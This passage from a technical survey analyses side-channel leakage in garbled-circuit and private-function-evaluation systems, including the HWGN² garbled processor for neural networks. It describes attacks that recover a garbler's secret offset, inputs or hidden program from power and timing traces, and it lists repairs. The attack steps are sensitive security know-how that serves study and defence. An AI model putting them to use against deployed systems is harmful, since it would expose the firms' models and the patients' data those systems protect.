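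Without fresh garbling, the chip's memory accesses could leak the values in the circuit. Each AND gate has only three stored rows, because the evaluator can calculate the row at position 0, 0 from the input labels. When both pointer bits are 0, the chip skips a memory access, and an observer can see this in the timing. This is harmless if the garbler draws new pointer bits for every run, but if the firm reused the circuit, a skip at a given gate would always mean the same pair of values.

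Järvinen and colleagues measured speed and size but not leakage. Their claim that the chip does not leak rests on the proof.

### Devices that leak but keep working

The firm might prefer to give the hospital a device that works indefinitely without new garbled circuits. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues studied this in *Program Obfuscation with Leaky Hardware* (2011). In their design, the hospital receives the program under homomorphic encryption, runs it on its data and uses a small device to decrypt the answer. The hospital must also prove that the ciphertext came from running that program on some input. Otherwise the hospital could have the device decrypt the program.

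The device's work per input does not grow with the program, because checking the proof takes much less computation than running the program. But the device contains a decryption key, so leakage from it matters.

Bitansky and colleagues show that a single leaky device is not enough to hide every program, even if it leaks only one bit, provided the attacker can choose which function of the device's memory that bit reveals. Suppose such a device were secure. The firm could then publish the software and a complete description of the device, including its secrets. Any yes-or-no answer an attacker could compute from this text would be a one-bit leak, which the device is supposed to withstand. The published text would therefore be a virtual black box for any program, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible.

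Their solution splits the device into several components that leak separately. The attacker controls the network between the components and can learn a limited amount about each one in every period. At the end of each period, the components refresh their secrets and erase the old ones. The construction uses a method by Goldwasser and Rothblum for making circuits withstand leakage. Goldwasser and Rothblum's 2012 paper *How to Compute in the Presence of Leakage* addressed the same problem for any algorithm that runs an unlimited number of times while an attacker sees part of its internal state.

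One-time programs avoid the impossibility result because they restrict where the leakage comes from. The attacker may see everything on the evaluating chip but nothing in the unread cells of the one-time memories. If a single leaked bit could depend on all the unread cells together, it could reveal part of f(x′) for a second input x′.

### A garbled processor for neural networks

Hashemi, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to neural networks in *HWGN2*. They aimed to hide the architecture as well as the weights from someone who owns the chip, chooses its inputs and records its power use and radiation. Each masked network needs its own circuit design, whereas HWGN² runs networks as programs on a garbled MIPS processor, so the same chip can run different networks.

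The evaluator's chip is a modified version of Plasma, an open-source MIPS processor, running on an FPGA. An ordinary computer acts as the firm and prepares all the garbled material in advance, so the chip only evaluates. The processor keeps its full instruction set because a reduced one could give hints about the program.

The chip works in two modes. It can receive the garbled instructions one at a time, erasing each before it accepts the next, or it can receive the whole program at once. The test network recognises handwritten digits and has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 units and 10 outputs. At 20 megahertz, the results were:

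| | Unprotected processor | One instruction at a time | Whole program at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic units (look-up tables) | 1,773 | 1,775 | 94,701 |
| Flip-flops, which store one bit each | 1,255 | 1,278 | 52,534 |
| Oblivious-transfer interactions | None | 2,346 | 2 |
| Time per prediction | Not reported | 3.25 seconds | 0.68 seconds |
| Data per prediction | None | 12.39 megabytes | 619 megabytes |

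These times exclude the firm's preparation. In the first mode, a version with weights of only +1 or −1 took 2.31 seconds and used 9.71 megabytes.

Hashemi and colleagues compare their design, HWGN², with RedCrypt, an accelerator that takes 0.63 seconds and uses 111,000 logic units. They describe HWGN² as almost as fast with 62.5 times fewer logic units, but this combines the speed of one mode with the size of the other. The fast mode uses only 15% fewer units than RedCrypt, and the small mode is five times slower.

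They also expect the protocol to stay fast over slow connections because Yao's method needs a constant number of rounds. That is true of the fast mode, but the small mode has 2,346 interactions. If each took 10 milliseconds on a real network, they would add about 23 seconds of delay.

Hashemi and colleagues also describe a version of HWGN² meant to guard against a dishonest firm, in which the firm garbles its program more than 40 times. The hospital runs 40 of these copies on the same input and rejects them if the answers differ. This catches a firm that corrupts some of the copies. But if every copy contains the same wrong function, the answers agree and the hospital notices nothing. The hospital can't check the function without knowing it, and HWGN² is meant to keep it secret.

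They also claim that hiding the function protects against an attack on the global offset Δ that Levi and Hazay (2023) describe in *Garbled Circuits from an SCA Perspective*. But Δ belongs to the garbler and should never reach the evaluator's chip.

### What the leakage tests measured

Hashemi and colleagues used a standard test that compares two groups of traces. For one group the chip always gets the same input, and for the other it gets random inputs. At each moment in the trace, the test computes

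t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where μ is a group's average power use, s its standard deviation and n its number of traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of a leak. Small leaks show up only with many traces. If the averages differ by 0.1 and both standard deviations are 10, then 5,000 traces per group give a t of 0.5, and a million per group give about 7.

The unprotected processor exceeded the threshold with 10,000 traces in total. HWGN² stayed below it with 2 million. This held in both modes, with ordinary and binary weights, and for both power and radiation. Each prediction of the large network took several seconds at the clock speed chosen for the measurements, so the tests used a smaller network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 5 units and 10 outputs. Each run took 312 milliseconds, so 2 million runs still add up to about a week of computing.

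The small network has about 4,000 weights, compared with 2.9 million in the large one. Hashemi and colleagues argue that the small network is representative because the chip executes one instruction after another and neural networks repeat the same steps. That seems reasonable for the leakage of a single instruction but less convincing for the architecture, since a larger network gives an attacker longer and more regular stretches to recognise.

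The result is good evidence that the usual attack on weights would fail. If the traces do not depend on the input, an attacker who examines each point in time separately has nothing to correlate. The test compares only averages, so it could miss a leak that appears when an attacker combines several points in time, like the one that defeated the masked activation function.

The test also cannot detect leakage that is the same for every input. If the chip used slightly more power for each multiplication than for each addition, an attacker could read off the sequence of operations, but that sequence would be the same in both groups, so its effect would cancel out in μ₁ − μ₂. The effect of loading a secret weight from memory before processing the input would cancel out too. All the traces in a comparison came from the same network, so the test provides little evidence about whether the chip hides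 which network it runs.

Even a perfect design should fail the test if the trace includes the decoding of the answer. The fixed input always gives the same answer and the random inputs give different ones, so the two groups should differ at that point. Since t stayed low throughout, either the trace didn't include the decoding or the decoding leaked too little for the test to detect.

To test whether the architecture leaked, Hashemi and colleagues relied on a visual comparison of radiation traces. They recorded 100,000 traces of a network with hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 units, the same one that Batina's team used in *CSI NN*. A trace from the unprotected processor showed where each layer began and a peak for each sigmoid. A randomly chosen trace from HWGN² showed no such pattern.

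This is weak evidence, because the attacks on GPUs used trained predictors to find layers, so the layers didn't need to be visible to the eye. An attacker could also average many traces to remove noise. The irregular trace is a little surprising, because the private garbled processor in TinyGarble performs the same operations for every instruction, so its trace should repeat one pattern.

### Whether the chip decodes its instructions

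A possible explanation is that HWGN² does not treat all instructions alike. Hashemi and colleagues describe how the chip handles an instruction in the small mode:

1. It receives a garbled instruction and a mapping that covers all the garbled instructions it may need.
2. The instruction handler looks up the instruction in the mapping and converts it into operation codes, which tell the processor what to do.
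3. The handler sends these codes to the arithmetic unit and erases the instruction.

TinyGarble keeps the choice of operation encrypted throughout, but in HWGN² the arithmetic unit seems to receive the actual operation. Hashemi and colleagues write that two garbled versions of an instruction look different to the chip, although "the generated OP corresponding to them is the same", which means the operation code is not a fresh random label each time.

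If the codes are in the clear, the chip breaks the condition that it decode no secret except y. An attacker could learn what a multiplication looks like in a trace and then search for that pattern, as attackers do with unprotected chips. HWGN² would then resemble the shielded processor that Goldwasser and colleagues rejected, which also decrypts each instruction before executing it.

An even simpler attack would require no measurements. The chip converts the instruction using only the mapping and the garbled instruction, both of which the firm sends to the hospital. A hospital that recorded these messages could do the same conversion on an ordinary computer and read the operations. Hashemi and colleagues say that the evaluator lacks the key to decrypt the instructions, but they do not explain how the chip converts them without it.

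The codes could still be garbled when they reach the arithmetic unit. The chip would then need a hash function or a cipher to open the garbled tables and carry out the operation. The SHA-256 unit on Järvinen and colleagues' chip took about 3,000 logic cells, while HWGN² has only two more logic units than the unprotected processor. The units of logic differ between the two chips, but not by a factor of a thousand, so the added logic is too small to hold a hash unit of that size. The processor could run a cipher in software, but the published description does not include this step.

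### How the weights enter the calculation

The data volume raises a similar question. Hashemi and colleagues state that the circuit for the large network has 9,380 gates, four for each of the 2,345 instructions. The network has about 2.9 million weights:

784 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 10 = 2,910,208

A circuit of 9,380 two-input gates has at most 18,760 gate inputs, so even if every weight were a single bit, one pass through the circuit could use fewer than 1% of the weights. The chip could run the same gates many times with different weights, as TinyGarble does with its one-bit adder, but the firm would have to send new tables each time.

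The reported 12.39 megabytes are too few for that. Even one 16-byte label per weight would take 46.6 megabytes, and a 32-bit weight normally needs 32 labels. At the earlier estimate of 1,824 tables per weight, the network would need 5.3 billion tables, or about 170 gigabytes. The chip runs 65 million clock cycles in 3.25 seconds, so it would have to open about 80 tables per cycle.

Binary weights reduce the work but do not remove the discrepancy. Multiplying by +1 or −1 needs no garbled tables with free-XOR, but adding up the results still takes about one AND gate per weight. That makes 2.9 million tables, or 93 megabytes, compared with the reported 9.71 megabytes.

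Hashemi and colleagues also tested a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which has about 118,000 weights and needed 2.95 megabytes in the small mode. The large network has 25 times as many weights but needed only 4.2 times as much data. If the weights arrived as labels and the chip multiplied them with garbled tables, the data should grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. RedCrypt's figure for the large network, 5,520 megabytes, is much closer to what garbled arithmetic would need.

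The 9,380 gates may describe only a part of the calculation that the chip repeats. Or the weights may reach the arithmetic unit in another form, such as plain numbers in the chip's memory. An attacker might then read them from the chip's power use as it loads them, and the fixed-input test would not detect this leak. Hashemi and colleagues state that the protocol protects the weights but do not explain how the weights enter the circuit. Until that is explained, 12.39 megabytes is not a reliable estimate of what hiding a network of this size requires.

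### A test that would match the claim

No other group seems to have repeated the measurements. Casalino and colleagues cite HWGN² in their 2026 paper, but they attacked a different defence, MACPruning. A replication would need the design files, or at least a full account of the garbled instructions and the mapping.

A better experiment would follow Hoang's definition without a simulator, in which the attacker has to tell two functions apart. The firm could run referral rules A and D on the input 1, 0, 1, for which both output 1, and record a million traces of each, with fresh garbling every time. If t exceeded the threshold at any point, the chip would be leaking something about the rule that Φsize does not permit.

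For neural networks, the two programs should have the same number of steps but different layers in one experiment, and the same layers but different weights in another. The experimenters should also train a predictor on traces from many known networks and test whether it can identify the architecture of new ones. HWGN² can already run different networks on the same chip, so these experiments would need new programs but no new hardware.

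## Side-channel attacks on the party that garbles

The garbler's machine lacks the evaluator's protection because it handles both labels of every wire, the global offset Δ and its own input bits. If the firm garbles its classifier, those input bits include the weights.

Most garbling so far has run on powerful servers, but Levi and Hazay expect it to spread to phones, cars and other small devices, whose power consumption is easier to measure. On a rented server, the cloud provider or another customer may be able to measure how long the garbler's program takes to run.

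In private function evaluation (PFE) with a universal circuit or a garbled processor, the hidden program is one of the garbler's inputs. An attack that recovers those inputs should therefore recover the function too. Researchers have published three attacks on garbling software but tested none on a hidden program, so this conclusion is an inference from how the attacks work.

### What an attacker can do with Δ

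In the AND-gate example, where b = 0, let A and B be the labels that the hospital holds for a and b. With Δ, it could open all four rows:

| Labels the hospital uses | Output label it finds |
|---|---|
| A and B | C |
| A ⊕ Δ and B | C |
| A and B ⊕ Δ | C ⊕ Δ |
| A ⊕ Δ and B ⊕ Δ | C |

Only the inputs 1 and 1 give a different output, so A and B ⊕ Δ must both stand for 1. The firm's secret bit is therefore 1, which an honest run with b = 0 would not have revealed. The same test works with half-gates, even though they have only two rows, because the evaluator can compute the correct output label for any of the four pairs.

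### Reading Δ from power consumption

Levi and Hazay's attacker measures the garbler's power consumption and listens to the network, where it sees one label for each of the garbler's input bits. If one of these labels, A, belongs to an input of an AND gate, the garbler uses A in two of the gate's four rows and A ⊕ Δ in the other two. Since the attacker knows A, it can guess Δ one byte at a time. For each of the 256 possible values, it predicts how many 1s the byte of A ⊕ Δ contains, makes a similar prediction for the next step of the encryption, and checks which guess best fits the power trace. Attackers recover a neural network's weights from known inputs in much the same way.

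The garbler draws a new Δ for every circuit, so the attacker has only one run from which to recover it. The attacker therefore combines measurements of several gates from the same trace, taken at several moments in each encryption. The attacker must also identify which rows contain A ⊕ Δ. A random guess is right half the time, so with eight gates about one attempt in 256 gets them all right. The attack still narrows down Δ considerably if the guess is wrong for up to a third of the gates.

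In simulations with eight AND gates, Levi and Hazay report a success rate of 0.7 for the first guess alone and 0.65 for having the right value among the first five guesses. These figures must be swapped, because extra guesses cannot lower the success rate. With ten measured moments per encryption, every simulated attack succeeded.

The simulations recover the 16 bytes of Δ one at a time. If the rate of 0.7 refers to a single byte, the first guess would be right for all 16 only about 0.3% of the time, though the attacker could then try the next-best candidates. With only three gates, the attack reduced the uncertainty about Δ from 128 bits to about 48, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to search every possibility.

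Levi and Hazay also used power measurements from a 32-bit ARM processor running AES encryption. An attacker who assumed only that more 1s mean more power did rather poorly, but one who had first studied a copy of the device did much better, with as few as four to six measured moments for each predicted value. These tests assumed perfectly aligned traces, and most also assumed that the attacker knew the right rows. They expect the signal to be weaker in dedicated garbling hardware, where an attacker would need more gates.

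### Whether current software is exposed to this attack

The attack works on gate encryptions that process the two input labels separately. *Reading It like an Open Book*, a 2024 study by Shen and Jin, states that it does not work on the encryption that the major garbling frameworks use. This method first combines both labels with a public number T for the gate:

2A ⊕ 4B ⊕ T

The multiplications by 2 and 4 are simple, publicly known operations on the labels. An eavesdropper who knows A but not B cannot predict the combined value. Levi and Hazay themselves suggest this method as a fix.

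However, software that uses half-gates again encrypts the two labels separately. In the code that Shen and Jin reproduce from the framework ABY3, the garbler encrypts A and A ⊕ Δ one after the other, each combined only with a public number. An eavesdropper who knows A could apparently make the same predictions as before. Nobody seems to have tried the Δ attack on this code, so current frameworks may still be vulnerable.

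Even the combined encryption may not help if the attacker is the evaluator, here the hospital. The hospital knows A, B and T, so it can compute the combined value. The garbler also encrypts this value XORed with 2Δ, with 4Δ, and with both. The hospital could guess 2Δ byte by byte and then calculate Δ, but it would have to measure the firm's garbling machine. It could do so if, for instance, the firm had installed that machine in the hospital.

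### Whether hiding the function stops the Δ attack

The claim that function privacy protects HWGN² from this attack has some basis, because Levi and Hazay's attacker uses knowledge of the circuit to divide the trace into gates and to find the AND gates that receive the garbler's inputs.

But universal circuits and garbled processors are public, so an attacker knows where the AND gates are, whatever program the firm enters.

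A better explanation for the immunity is that the chip measured in HWGN² only evaluates. Levi and Hazay consider their attack impossible against an evaluator, because it opens only one row per gate and never combines a known label with Δ. This would also hold if both parties knew the program. The ordinary computer that garbled the material for HWGN² does handle Δ, but the leakage tests did not measure that computer.

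A universal circuit could even make the attack easier. Every switch has an AND gate that takes a programming bit whose label the eavesdropper sees. Levi and Hazay used eight suitable gates, while a universal circuit for a function of a thousand gates has about 30,000. All of them share one Δ, so the attacker could average out far more noise. A hospital that had found Δ could repeat the four-row test at every switch and read the hidden wiring.

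### Timing the garbler's input

A second attack, Goblin, recovers the garbler's input bits directly from the software's running time. Hashemi, Forte and Ganji, who also worked on HWGN², present it in *Time Is Money, Friend!* They consider it more powerful than the attack on Δ, arguing that Δ alone would not fully reveal the garbler's input. That is plausible for an eavesdropper, who doesn't have the hospital's labels because oblivious transfer encrypts them. But the hospital has a label for every wire and can use the four-row test.

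Goblin exploits the way some programs select the garbler's labels. If an input bit is 0, the program sends the label it has already drawn. If the bit is 1, it first fetches Δ from memory and XORs it with that label. Bits with the value 1 therefore take slightly longer. The attack has four steps:

1. A second program on the same processor keeps filling the cache, the processor's fast memory, with useless data. The garbler's program then has to fetch Δ from the much slower main memory, which increases the difference in time.
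2. The attacker records how many clock cycles each gate at the circuit's input takes.
3. It separates the XOR gates from the others and rescales the times within each group, because the type of gate affects the time far more than the input bit does.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the gates into two groups, and the group with the longest time gets the value 1.

The attacker needs only one run and no copy of the machine to practise on. Hashemi and colleagues tested Goblin on the frameworks JustGarble, TinyGarble and Obliv-C with five functions, including AES, a multiplier and an adder. They gave most functions 1,000 random inputs. For AES, Goblin recovered more than 90% of the garbler's bits on average, even with half-gates. It recovered almost all the bits that entered AND gates, but between 65% and 100% of those that entered XOR gates, depending on the function.

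Without the program that fills the cache, the success rate for JustGarble and Obliv-C could fall close to 50%, the rate of random guessing. TinyGarble still leaked about 95% of the bits because it does not keep Δ at a fixed place in memory.

Hashemi and colleagues timed each gate by adding commands to the frameworks' source code to read the processor's cycle counter before and after the gate. A real attacker cannot edit the firm's program and would have to detect the start and end of each gate from outside, for example through the cache. The measured success rates are therefore the best case for an attacker.

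### The order of the AES calls

Shen and Jin's own attack uses the order in which the garbler encrypts the rows of a gate. For the AND gate in the example, a typical program makes four AES calls in this order:

1. A0 and B0
2. A0 and B1
3. A1 and B0
4. A1 and B1

To open its row, the evaluator must repeat exactly one of these calls. The hospital holds A1 and B0, so it repeats the third. An attacker who measures both machines can compare the hospital's trace with the garbler's four and see that it matches the third, whose position reveals that a = 1 and b = 0. The attacker doesn't need to know any labels or messages, and the method works for AND gates anywhere in the circuit.

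They found this order in all seven open-source frameworks they examined: JustGarble, TinyGarble, ABY, ABY3, Obliv-C, EMP-toolkit and MOTION. Half-gates split the four calls into two pairs, but each pair also has a fixed order. To test the attack, they ran AES on random labels and measured the power consumption:

| Devices | Gates tested | Gates identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One ARM processor playing both parties | 2,000 | 100% |
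| Two reprogrammable chips | 20,000 | 79.6% |
| Two different ARM processors | 5,000 | 100% |

Random guessing would identify 25% of the gates. The 100% figures depend on choosing good moments in the trace. Using the whole trace on the single processor lowered the result to 92%. On the reprogrammable chips, the sensor was part of the chip's logic, as it might be if an attacker rented space on the same chip in a cloud. The sensor took only 20 measurements per AES call.

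These tests show that an attacker can recognise a repeated AES call, but they didn't measure a complete framework running. The attacker would also have to divide two long traces into individual gates, which Shen and Jin assumed it had already done. The most plausible attacker is a cloud provider that hosts both parties. Secure computation normally assumes that the two parties do not share what they know, but here an outsider can combine their secrets without either party's help.

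The hospital itself could be a more dangerous attacker if it had access to the firm's garbling machine. It already knows the exact input of the AES call it repeats, so it would not need a second trace to recognise that call in the garbler's trace. Shen and Jin did not test this variant.

### From the garbler's input to the hidden program

For an ordinary circuit, these attacks have to succeed in a single run, because the garbler's data may change in the next. But a firm that hides its classifier enters the same program every time. Fresh garbling changes the labels but not the programming bits, so an attacker can guess each bit in runs for many patients and take a majority vote. Suppose each guess is right 80% of the time, about the rate on the reprogrammable chips. If the errors are independent, the majority after 21 runs is wrong for about one bit in a thousand.

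As the attacker, the hospital could also check the recovered classifier by running it on patients whose answers it already has. If the answers differ, it could change the bits it is least sure of and try again. Shen and Jin propose a similar check within a single run, using the known circuit to test whether the guesses for different gates are consistent.

With a universal circuit, each switch's programming bit goes straight into an AND gate, the type of gate that both Goblin and the AES-order attack work best on. With a garbled processor, the AES-order attack would reveal values on the wires that carry the current instruction, so the attacker could follow the program as it ran.

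In the PFE protocols that rewire labels, the hospital garbles and the firm evaluates. An attack on the garbler would then reveal the patient's data but not the wiring, which stays on the firm's machine. That machine is still at risk, because the firm uses the unencrypted wiring to decide which labels or ciphertexts to combine. If its memory accesses followed the wiring, an observer could work out the circuit from the addresses.

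### Repairs and whether the frameworks use them

The garbler can make the order of its AES calls harmless with almost no extra computation by encrypting the rows in the order of the random pointer bits that the labels already carry. In the opening example, A1 and B0 have position 0, 0, so their call would come first, but in the next run it could come anywhere. Matching the traces would then reveal only the random pointer bits. One garbling function in Obliv-C already orders its calls this way, but the half-gates function that programmers use more often does not.

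Goblin requires a different repair, in which the program prepares the labels for both 0 and 1 every time and chooses between them without branching, so that both values take equally long. An automatic tool that searches for branches on secret data found none in EMP-toolkit or ABY, but found 11 in JustGarble, 4 in Obliv-C, and 4 or 7 in TinyGarble, depending on the optimisation. Restricting access to precise timers is less reliable because an attacker can build a timer by running a simple counter, and it also interferes with ordinary programs.

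These two repairs do not prevent the attack on Δ. To prevent it, Levi and Hazay suggest placing an XOR gate before each exposed AND gate, with a constant 0 as the second input, whose label the eavesdropper doesn't know. The extra gate needs no table with free-XOR. But the evaluator knows the label, so this would not stop a hospital that evaluates the circuit and also measures the garbler.

Masking AES protects against both types of attacker because it randomises the values computed during encryption. Levi and Hazay estimate its overhead at a factor of 2 to 10. They think a simple version would be enough because the attacker gets so few measurements of each Δ. Shen and Jin mention encryption methods designed to withstand leakage as a more efficient alternative to stronger masking.

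The firm could also do without free-XOR, so that the gates no longer share a secret. This would add a lot of overhead to PFE in particular, because each switch in a universal circuit has three XOR gates and one AND gate, and so would need four tables instead of one.

Hashemi and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the three frameworks affected by Goblin. Shen and Jin examined the latest versions of seven frameworks available on 28 May 2024 and still found the revealing order in all of them. Neither paper reports any fixes, so a firm that wants to use one of these frameworks should check the current code itself. Checking for secret-dependent branches is not enough, because EMP-toolkit and ABY had none and still had the revealing AES order.

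### Similar leaks in homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption has no garbler, but its software can leak in similar ways. *RevEAL* (Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on older versions of Microsoft's SEAL library. To encrypt a message, the library drew small random errors and ran different code for positive and negative ones. A single power trace of the encryption revealed enough about the errors for an attacker to recover the message. This attack threatens the hospital's data, since the hospital encrypts it.

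The model is exposed on the firm's server, which multiplies the encrypted data by unencrypted weights. The hospital produced those ciphertexts and knows every number in them. If it could measure the server, it could try to find the weights by correlation, as attackers do on unprotected chips. Circuit privacy would not prevent this, because it only limits what the returned ciphertext reveals.
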